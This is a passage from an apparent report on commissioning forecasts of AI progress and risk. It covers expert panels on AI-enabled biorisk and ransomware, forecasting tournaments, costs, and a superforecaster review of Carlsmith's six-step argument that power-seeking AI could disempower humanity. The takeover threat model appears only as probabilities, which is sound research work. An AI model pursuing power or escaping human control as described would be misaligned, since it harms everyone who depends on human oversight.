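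Economists applied the same method to six policy proposals, estimating how each would affect growth and participation in the labour force. They expected the largest boost to growth from a huge federal AI research programme, which 56% of them supported. More of them (72%) supported retraining for displaced workers, though they expected it to add only 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. Only 14% of the economists, compared with 57% of the public, supported a job guarantee, which the economists thought would bring the most people into the labour force. The economists therefore weren't simply ranking policies by their effects on growth and participation.

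The two surveys produced quite different forecasts. The economists expected AI to assist with about 10% of US working hours in 2030, whereas the median LEAP expert had said 18% a few months earlier. For AI's share of US electricity in 2030, the economists forecast 4% and the LEAP experts 7%. The Forecasting Research Institute was involved in both surveys, and economists on LEAP had given much the same forecasts as its other experts. The differences probably come from who took part, what background figures they saw and how long they spent thinking, any of which can apparently cut a median nearly in half.

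Conditional forecasts also have to be consistent with the same person's overall forecasts, and people find that difficult. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 20% chance and, if it happens, gives growth above 7% a 10% chance. Their overall probability of growth above 7% must then be at least 2%, so an overall forecast below that is a contradiction. Karger and colleagues checked the answers for simpler contradictions and asked participants to revise them. Even so, when they fitted full probability distributions to the economists' forecasts, between 11% and 21% were inconsistent in this way, depending on the question and the date. A funder who commissions conditional forecasts should budget for staff to find these contradictions while the participants are still available to fix them.

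## Small expert panels for biological and cyber risk from AI

An AI company deciding whether to release a model may want to estimate how much the model would add to the risk of an epidemic or a wave of ransomware. A regulator who sets a limit on acceptable risk needs the same kind of estimate to check whether companies comply. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers have no comparable limit, partly because their tests measure what a model can do but not how much harm would follow. Small panels of domain experts can estimate that harm. They involve far fewer people than the surveys of AI researchers, but each person may answer dozens of connected questions.

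### How the IDEA protocol works

The best-documented panels on cyber risk use the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a modified version of the Delphi method, which the 2022 tournament also resembled. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains how to apply the protocol to AI.

First, each expert studies the background material and answers alone. For every quantity, they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. The experts then see each other's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who tries to clear up ambiguous wording and get people to share evidence but doesn't push for agreement. Finally, the experts make new estimates alone, and the organisers combine these mathematically.

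Suppose an expert thinks an attack has a 40% chance of succeeding and is 80% confident that the true figure is between 30% and 60%. The organisers fit a probability curve that peaks at 40% and has 80% of its area in that range. A less confident expert would get a wider curve, so the final result reflects each expert's uncertainty as well as the differences between experts' estimates.

### What biologists expected from AI

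In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) studied how large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might affect the risk of an epidemic. They asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that 59% of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% knew only biosecurity and 17% knew only laboratory biology. The places they came from included leading molecular biology labs, think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity, so some had probably been worried about the subject for years.

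| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are demanding. Developers of the most advanced models would have to keep them proprietary and stop users from bypassing the models' restrictions. Major economies would also have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about 90% of the extra risk in the influenza scenario, or at least 850 expected deaths a year (own calculation, counting each epidemic as 100,000 deaths). That estimate doesn't apply to the 1.5% scenario.

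The median respondent thought AI would match the top virologists after 2030 on a test of how to fix problems in complicated virology experiments. When the researchers tested human teams for comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025, three months before the study came out. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on the test's questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%.

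The experts' estimate for 2028 should not necessarily be 1.5% now. Someone who thought this milestone was at least five years away may have assumed that an AI that reached it would also be good at many other things. When the milestone arrives early, they learn that AI is improving quickly, but also that the test may be a weaker sign of danger than they had assumed. The organisers would have to ask the panel again to find out how much each of these affects the estimate.

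### A laboratory trial surprises the forecasters

A later study compared experts' predictions with the results of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. It randomly assigned each to use either the internet alone or the internet and mid-2025 AI models, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

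| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to five successes without AI and four with it (own calculation). These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI. But if the median forecast had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded. Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, although the groups of forecasters were so small that chance could explain the differences. The virologists may have forgotten how hard basic laboratory work is for beginners.

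Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Their median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 people lowering their estimates, nine raising them and 30 leaving them unchanged. This survey also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with those of the earlier panel. The forecasters' median estimate would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

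The two panels erred in opposite directions. AI did well on a written test sooner than the first panel expected, while the second panel overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. A forecaster who made both mistakes could still reach a sensible estimate of the overall risk by luck. Checking each step separately reveals such errors and lets the organisers correct them without waiting for an epidemic.

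Parry and colleagues also found that forecasts of outbreak risk were much closer together in the second survey. But the forecasters had seen each other's predictions as well as the trial results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

### From a hacking test to a risk figure

In cybersecurity, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, have tried to turn AI test scores into expected losses. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with a single step in an attack on a large company. In the scenario, criminals have already got in by sending employees convincing fake emails, and now need to build and install malicious software. Professional forecasters in another study had put the criminals' chance of succeeding at this step without AI at 25%.

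The researchers wanted to know how that figure would change as AI improved. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. They showed the experts five of the puzzles in order of difficulty. For each, they asked how likely the criminals would be to succeed if that puzzle were the hardest their AI could reliably solve. The experts worked in two groups, with 15 minutes for each puzzle. The table gives the averages of their second estimates, calculated for this report from the individual answers.

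| Fastest human solution | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Both groups thought that AI able to solve only the easiest puzzle would make little difference. They were 34 points apart on the hardest puzzle, although by then group A had three people and group B only two. Members of group A reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited technical skills, so an AI that could solve such a puzzle would help them a lot. Members of group B thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles, which are neat, isolated problems, and that few criminals know how to get the most out of AI.

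Discussion helped, but it may also have hurt. One expert in group B lowered their answer for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30% after talking to the others, which suggests that the discussion cleared up a misunderstanding. But on the four-hour puzzle, the gap between the groups grew from 18 to 25 points after discussion (own calculation), mainly because one member of group A moved from 40% to 55%. If the researchers had used only one group, they would have found fairly close agreement on either about 70% or 38%. A funder can guard against this cheaply by asking for at least two separate groups.

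To see what the disagreement means for losses, suppose 50 gangs each make four attempts a year, and a successful attack costs $10 million. Suppose also that the fake emails work half the time, and that gangs who install their software achieve their aims 40% of the time. These figures are invented, but the 25% is the study's baseline. Expected losses without AI are

50 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4 × $10 million = $100 million a year.

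If AI can solve the hardest puzzle, this rises to $152 million using group B's estimate and about $287 million using group A's. The added risk is therefore $52 million or about $187 million, depending on which of the two small groups is right. Neither figure accounts for disagreement about the other five numbers.

### Nine experts and 50 estimates each

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) extended the method to whole attacks. It presents models of nine kinds of attack, from amateur email fraud to spying by governments. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. Nine human experts provided estimates for the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the others, the researchers relied on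 AI systems playing the part of experts.

The ransomware model has ten factors that AI might affect. The experts estimated most of them at five levels of AI ability, so each person made up to 50 estimates of four numbers each, then repeated the process after a discussion. They don't have to do this again for every new AI model, because anyone can look up the risk that corresponds to the new model's test score, at least until AI can solve all the puzzles in the test.

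The lookup is fairly crude, though. Anthropic ran 37 of the 42 Cybench puzzles on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved about 20. The researchers assumed that it would have failed the other five, giving a score of 48%, and that the puzzles it could solve were the easiest 48%. The hardest of those had taken the fastest human team about 45 minutes. But the experts had given estimates for only five puzzles, and the hardest of these that the model could apparently solve had taken the fastest team 11 minutes. The figures for "current" AI therefore came from a puzzle that took about a quarter as long as the hardest one the model could apparently solve.

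The researchers then combined the estimates by simulation. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's probability curves, multiplies the values together and repeats the process many times. Using one expert at a time keeps a pessimist's high estimates together instead of mixing them with an optimist's low ones. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the average of the fitted curve is

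(a + 4m + b) / 6,

where m is the expert's best guess and a and b are the lower and upper limits of the curve. If the best guess is 200 gangs and the limits are 150 and 1,000, the average is 325. One high upper limit has raised the figure by more than 60%, and several factors like this multiply together.

This probably helps explain the result for the human panel. The average total risk with AI was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a minority of very high outcomes determined the headline figure. A funder who received only the average could not know this.

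The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. One of their widest disagreements about probabilities was over whether victims would pay. A hacking test gives little idea of how well an AI can negotiate a ransom. The experts also argued about whether AI would bring in new criminals. Some pointed out that the main barrier to joining a ransomware gang isn't technical. LockBit, a well-known gang, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could do without a gang by using old, freely available ransomware code, although victims may not take an unknown attacker's threats seriously.

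Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. One person estimated a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. A staff member could raise problems like these with the expert while the study is still running.

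The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't improve, which probably makes the risk look too high. But they also ask experts about average damage and don't model extreme losses separately, which probably makes it look too low. The second problem matters more to a funder who is mainly worried about catastrophes.

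### Finding experts and paying them

Experts who know both AI and the relevant hazard are hard to recruit. For the ransomware model, the researchers approached 43 people and nine agreed. For the earlier pilot, they invited 20 and 11 accepted, but after people withdrew, left early or misread the question, only five gave usable answers for every puzzle. The ransomware model is a Bayesian network, which links many probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues note that it is also hard to get well-calibrated estimates from experts for such models. Their report draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, but it isn't entirely independent evidence because Murray is one of its authors.

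The pilot paid participants who could accept money $200 for a two-hour session, so fees for the nine who attended came to at most $1,800. This was cheap, but participants had to ask about basic details of the attack, and the researchers think a clearer description and more time would produce better estimates. A full risk model takes up to a month of part-time work from each expert. If that means 40 hours at the pilot's rate of $100 an hour, nine experts would cost $36,000, or $720 for each of the panel's 50 estimates. Covering all nine kinds of attack this way would cost about $324,000 in fees (own calculations) and take up to nine months of each expert's spare time, so a shortage of willing experts would probably limit a funder sooner than the budget would.

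Nuclear safety and environmental regulation are the obvious comparisons, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the EPA both use formal elicitation. They are more useful for learning how to run a panel than for estimating what one on AI would cost. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, and the reactor changes little from year to year, so an expensive study can stay useful for a long time. Jackson and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI has no such fixed list of failures. They also think progress will depend on institutions that can keep risk models up to date, so a funder should expect recurring costs.

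As a check on quality, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, after secretly replacing three of them and their rationales with false ones. The expert objected to all three. One reviewer doesn't prove much, but the test costs almost nothing and any funder could ask for it. If a reviewer missed the false numbers, that would be a reason to doubt the real ones.

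### Are estimates useful if nobody can score them?

Researchers can't score the panels' main estimates soon because, as with forecasts of extinction, the events are too rare. But they can test parts of an estimate much earlier, as they did with the virology test and the laboratory trial.

Numerical estimates also make disagreements easier to find and predictions easier to test. If one expert says that AI will increase cybercrime "significantly" and another says "moderately", they may mean the same thing. Murray and colleagues note that if an expert predicts a tenfold increase in losses, a few years of flat losses would count heavily against the model behind that prediction. In the pilot, the estimates showed that the experts mainly disagreed about whether puzzles resemble real attacks. More puzzles wouldn't settle that question, but an experiment that gives AI to only some attackers might.

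*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* shows how such an estimate can inform a spending decision. In its scenario, AI helps to plan attacks and raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths, or about $100 billion in damage, a year. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic and a loss of roughly $8 million per death (own calculations). A reader who doubts any of these numbers can change it and see whether a safeguard would still be worth its cost.

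Comparisons between estimates may also be more reliable than the estimates themselves. If the biologists' probabilities are all five times too high, for instance, safeguards would still cut the risk in the influenza scenario by about two-thirds. This holds only if the experts misjudge the risk with and without safeguards by the same factor, and they could be wrong about the safeguards for different reasons.

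The main objection to these panels is that precise numbers can hide ignorance the experts share. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that research on the subject was at an early stage, often speculative and limited in its methods. Experts who have all read the same few studies can agree closely and still be wrong. Both biological surveys produced a median of 0.3%, but the second took place after the first was published, so some forecasters may have started from the earlier figure.

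A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose each expert's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error of n experts is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Averaging the estimates of nine experts reduces the typical error to a third of a single expert's if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, nine experts reduce it only to about 75% of a single expert's, and 90 experts to 71% (own calculations). Nobody knows the correlation for AI risk, but it is probably well above zero. Once a panel has eight or ten good members, a funder will often learn more by paying for new evidence, such as a laboratory trial, and asking the same people to revise their estimates than by adding experts.

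## Prize tournaments and hired superforecasters

Specialists who know both AI and a particular hazard are scarce, but many people have a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects. A funder can attract these forecasters with an open contest that pays prizes for accuracy, or hire a panel of superforecasters through a company. Open Philanthropy has bought AI forecasts both ways and published what it paid.

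### What the AI contests cost

Open Philanthropy agreed to a $100,000 contract with Metaculus in July 2019, according to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament*. Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* lists a further $121,124 in March 2021 for Hypermind, which runs forecasting contests and prediction markets, to work with Metaculus on an AI tournament. The questions covered computer hardware, benchmark scores, research trends and the economics of AI.

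Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* tournament ran from December 2020 to May 2023, with $43,500 in prizes for accuracy and $6,500 for the five best essays on the future of AI. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counts 111 questions, with roughly 25 to 100 forecasters on each one he scored. Hypermind ran a smaller tournament on AI progress from February to April 2021. ActuIA's *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023* reports 26 questions and a prize fund of about $7,000.

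| Contest | Contract | Prizes | Questions | Contract cost per question (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | $100,000 | $50,000 | 111 | about $900 |
| Hypermind | $121,124 | about $7,000 | 26 | about $4,700 |

With 25 to 100 people on each question, Metaculus's price works out at $9 to $36 per individual forecast. If the prizes came on top of the contract, the cost per question rises to about $1,350. The contract may also have paid for an earlier round with invited forecasters, in which case the cost per question would be lower. At Hypermind, prizes equalled about 6% of the contract, so nearly all the money presumably went on running the contest and analysing the results.

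Two other payments are harder to count. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* records another $147,180 in March 2021 for forecasts on AI development but doesn't name the questions. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus forecasting tournaments* describes a $532,400 grant to Metaculus that supports contests between language models and human forecasters, rather than buying forecasts about AI.

### How accurate were the prize-winners' crowds?

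By June 2023, 69 of the 111 Metaculus questions had clear answers. Prieto gave the platform's combined forecast on each a logarithmic score. The score is positive when a forecast does better than spreading probability evenly over the allowed range, which requires no knowledge of AI. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus. About 30% of the forecasts did worse than the even spread.

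The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts as a whole showed no bias. In one of the largest misses, forecasters expected a dollar to buy about three times as much graphics chip performance by January 2022 as it actually did, because they hadn't foreseen how far chip prices would rise after the pandemic. On several benchmarks, they became more confident that the record would stand as months passed without a new one, and then a new paper beat it.

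Prieto suggests that the questions may have been unusually hard, or that forecasters may have worked on them less carefully than on others on the site. An earlier group of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on 11 questions of the same type. Choosing the right people might therefore matter more than offering prizes, but the two groups answered different questions, and 11 questions is a small sample.

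### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a narrower contest through Hypermind in 2021, also with Open Philanthropy's money. Forecasters predicted the best scores that AI systems would achieve on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, also appeared in the 2022 tournament.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
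|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. AI had almost reached 52% on MATH, the score forecasters expected for 2025. Progress fell short of forecasts only on the benchmark that measured robustness, a safety property.

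Part of the MATH error was bad luck. Google's Minerva model set the 50.3% record on the day the question resolved. If Google had published a day later, the best score would still have been about 7% and the crowd's forecast would have looked slightly too high. Benchmark scores can jump like this at any time, so a funder learns more from results on a series of dates than on one.

Low pay probably doesn't explain the errors either. The average payout was about $20 per person per forecast, because each benchmark's $5,000 prize fund was spread over four years and 60 to 70 people. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, and they gave only about a one-in-four chance that AI would score above 50% on MATH by 2026. Samotsvety's software also didn't have Hypermind's limit on how wide a range forecasters could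 enter.

By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, ranked the groups that made forecasts in 2022. He put the Metaculus crowd and himself at the top, followed by the AI experts from the 2022 tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind's forecasters last. In July 2022 Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt thought that combining the strengths of two existing models would give 74.2%.

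This ranking rests on only two benchmarks. The tournament also asked about 2024 instead of 2023, so Steinhardt had to compare its participants' forecasts with Metaculus's latest forecasts instead of outcomes. But his ranking of the tournament's experts and superforecasters matches the later results on AI benchmarks. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters put only a 5% chance on MATH scores above 55% by 2024, at about the time Minerva reached 50.3%. Some of them probably hadn't heard about Minerva. A sponsor could avoid that problem at almost no cost by sending every forecaster the current scores and updating the scores when a new record appears.

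### The forecasts for 2025

An open survey by AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, provides a more recent record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of the survey's 421 respondents with what happened by the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning research (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
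| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

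These forecasters did much better on benchmarks than Steinhardt's had. They were mostly early in their careers in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. People with such views tend to expect fast progress, and progress in 2025 was fast. FrontierMath was also somewhat easier for them to forecast because OpenAI's o3 model raised the record from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey.

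Even this unusually bullish group underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. Todd found that superforecasters also guessed too low for 2026, but by less.

Questions closer to catastrophic risk produced weaker forecasts. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three categories, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time (own calculation). A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category, which is a risk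 for any sponsor whose questions rely on a company's own definitions.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. We therefore can't learn much from these outcomes about whose view of the longer run is right, and the same was true of the short-run questions in the 2022 tournament.

### What prizes encourage

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty if forecasters are paid in proportion to their scores. Many contests pay only the top few, which can reward exaggerated forecasts instead. Suppose 50 people all think an event has a 20% chance of happening, and the best score wins $5,000. If everyone answers 20%, they tie and each can expect $100. Someone who answers 90% instead will win alone if the event happens, so their expected prize is $1,000 (own example). Over many unrelated questions, this gamble would usually fail. But a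 burst of AI progress can settle many questions at once, so an entrant might do well by betting on unusually fast or slow progress throughout.

Prizes also direct effort towards questions that resolve soon. Under Metaculus' 2020 rules for *Forecasting AI Progress*, entrants had to answer every question, including those that would resolve only after the judging, to qualify for a prize. Metaculus told them that these longer-range questions might be the most important but wouldn't affect their scores. Entrants who were short of time therefore had good reason to answer them hastily.

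Competition gives people a reason to keep their best arguments private, since a rival who reads them may overtake the author. Hypermind's question pages for Steinhardt's contest contained very little discussion. Metaculus set aside $6,500 for essays, only 13% of the prize money. An organiser can pay for reasons directly, as one contest did in early 2022. *Impactful Forecasting Prize results and reflections* reports a $1,500 award for an analysis of whether genetic engineering will raise IQ by at least ten points by 2050. After reading it, one of the judges lowered his own forecast from 56% to 50% and felt much surer of it. Paying for reasons produces reasoning that others can use, but the awards depend on a judge's opinion instead of a score.

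Some of the best-informed people can't contribute to a public forecast, whatever the prize, because they are employees or testers who have promised to keep unannounced results secret. One entrant in the Hypermind contest knew how well GPT-4 had done on MMLU months before OpenAI announced it, and stayed out of that question.

The need for clear resolution also limits what organisers ask. None of the 69 resolved questions in the Metaculus tournament was about harm from AI. The closest ones counted papers on AI safety and related subjects. Prieto doubted that some of the indicators were good measures of AI progress. For example, several questions used a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations. The forecasts cost only $900 a question, but a funder concerned with catastrophe could have used few of them.

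### Superforecasters review an argument

A hired panel can take on a question that would never work in a contest. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, set out an argument that AI systems which seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided it into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand their strategic position in the world.
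2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of these systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will amount to an existential catastrophe.

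Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report. The FTX Future Fund started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, collapsed. Participants first wrote reviews and gave probabilities alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform, apparently joined by other superforecasters. They made their last revisions in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) lists the panel's medians beside Carlsmith's original figures. Each running total below is the product of the figures in its column up to that step (own calculations).

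| Step | Carlsmith | Running total | Panel | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters found the first half of the argument more convincing than Carlsmith did, and their cumulative probability after three steps was twice his. After the fourth step, the two figures were fairly close. He and the superforecasters disagreed mainly about whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human control. A funder worried about very costly AI accidents would therefore get similar advice from both, but a funder worried only about extinction or permanent loss of control would get different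 advice.

The last step is whether a world run by AI systems would count as a catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this largely an ethical question and saw little reason to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing the panel's 40% for this step with his 95% raises the product of the panel's estimates to 0.5%.

### Three answers from one panel

When the superforecasters estimated the probability of the whole argument, their median was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. This estimate is even higher than the running product through step 5, although a catastrophe of this kind can't happen without step 5.

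The panel may still have been consistent, because multiplying the median forecasts for each step doesn't always give the median forecast for the whole argument. Suppose three people judge an argument with two steps. One gives the steps 90% and 20%, another gives them 20% and 90%, and the third gives both 20%. The median for each step is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. But two of the three people give the whole argument an 18% chance of being true, so the median overall forecast is 18% (own example). A funder who buys forecasts for an argument in steps should also ask for each person's overall probability and their answers for each step.

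People also dispute whether arguments of this kind push estimates down. When estimating each step, people may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, or may avoid probabilities near 100%. Six steps at 80% each multiply to only 26%. The survey asked reviewers whether multiplying their probabilities gave a different result from estimating the catastrophe directly. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, had objected more broadly to listing what must go wrong instead of what must go right. Participants in the adversarial collaboration also disagreed about which outcome to treat as the default.

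The panel also gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that AGI out of human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4% (own calculation). The longer period explains some of the difference from 1%. But the superforecasters had given the advanced systems in step 1 an 80% chance by 2070, twice their figure for AGI. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ but doubts that they differ enough to justify that gap.

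### Did the review change anyone's mind?

Carlsmith became somewhat less confident in his own view but didn't move far towards the panel's. He had read at least some of the written reviews and found few of their arguments persuasive. He was also unsure how much to trust superforecasters' numbers for distant events, and he already knew that many thoughtful people saw less risk than he did. Still, he accepted that the panel's lower numbers had to make him less worried, since higher ones would have made him more worried.

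The comparison with 5% also understates the disagreement. According to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10% within a year of writing the report. The panel's 1% was about a tenth of that later estimate.

Another group of good forecasters might have given a different answer. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere 2023) reports that Sempere's own group, Samotsvety, expected more dramatic change from AI than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did. A track record on short-term questions isn't enough to decide which group to hire, as the tournament's results also suggested.

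The written reviews make the exercise more useful than the 1% figure alone would, because they show where individual superforecasters disagreed with the argument. They also exposed errors in the data. The spreadsheet Carlsmith first received listed one reviewer as answering 0.01% to various questions, when the review itself called for entries such as "no answer" or "less than 0.5%". For a small risk, such a mistake could easily change the result by a factor of 50.

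### The price of a hired panel

Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment $231,000 for the review and the AGI forecasts. That is $21,000 per question (own calculation), if the six steps, the overall probability and four further questions each count as one. But much of the work was reading a long report and writing reviews of it, so this may not be a typical price.

A later contract, on global health funding, provides a price comparison. In March 2025 GiveWell, which recommends charities and makes grants, wanted to know how far the US government would cut spending on global health. GiveWell (2025) reports that 25 superforecasters answered six questions for $144,000, or $24,000 per question and $960 per superforecaster per question (own calculations). GiveWell and Open Philanthropy each paid half, according to Longterm Wiki's *Good Judgment Inc. Forecasts on US Foreign Aid Funding*, a copy of GiveWell's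 page on the contract.

Judging by the two contracts, a funder should expect to pay $20,000 to $25,000 per question. That is about 25 times what Open Philanthropy paid per question on Metaculus and about five times what it paid Hypermind. GiveWell received Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Global Health Spending* (2025), a report dated 25 March with three or four pages on most of its opening questions. Hypermind's 2021 contest also took less than two months, so speed alone doesn't justify the higher price.

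GiveWell asked its staff, Metaculus forecasters and experts from its own networks about the same topics, which allows a rare comparison of answers given at the same time.

| Source | US health aid in 2026, as a share of 2024 | Global Fund, share of requested money raised | Gavi, share of requested money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| External experts | 52% | 59% | 71% |
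| GiveWell staff | 36% | 66% | 71% |
| Metaculus | 71% | 79% | 96% |

The superforecasters and the experts gave the same forecast for total US health aid, but their forecasts for the Global Fund, which pays for work against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, differed by about $4.4 billion (own calculation). Better forecasts would be most useful where the two groups disagree like this, but GiveWell can't tell from the comparison which group to believe.

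The main weakness of relying on volunteers is that they choose which questions to answer. On Metaculus, questions about spending levels typically attracted three to eight forecasters, while simpler ones, such as whether the US programme against HIV would cease to exist, attracted 19 to 36. A hired panel answers whatever the client asks, including dull questions about budget lines.

The client still has to ask for the right quantity. GiveWell cared about money actually spent, but the superforecasters' range was for money Congress would approve. Staff multiplied that range by 80%, a separate forecast of the share the government would spend, and acknowledged that the result understated the uncertainty.

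Sempere argues that forecasts are more valuable when someone commissions them for a particular decision. GiveWell's contract came close to that, because GiveWell was deciding which funding gaps to prepare for and whether to demand better value from its grants. But it put little weight on any single number, and its main conclusion was that large cuts were plausible and hard to predict. The experts' answers alone, which ranged from 20% to 85% of 2024 spending, would also have supported that conclusion. An AI safety funder could save money by asking a few experts first and hiring a panel only if some numbers within the range of their answers would change its plans and others wouldn't.

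## Subsidised prediction markets on AI questions

A panel's forecasts start to go out of date as soon as its members stop work. A funder who wants a forecast that is updated as news arrives can instead pay for a prediction market that stays open until the question resolves. In an ordinary market, however, a trader must find someone who disagrees about the question and will accept the same price, which may never happen on an obscure question about AI safety. The economist Robin Hanson solved this problem by devising a rule under which the sponsor funds the other side of every trade.

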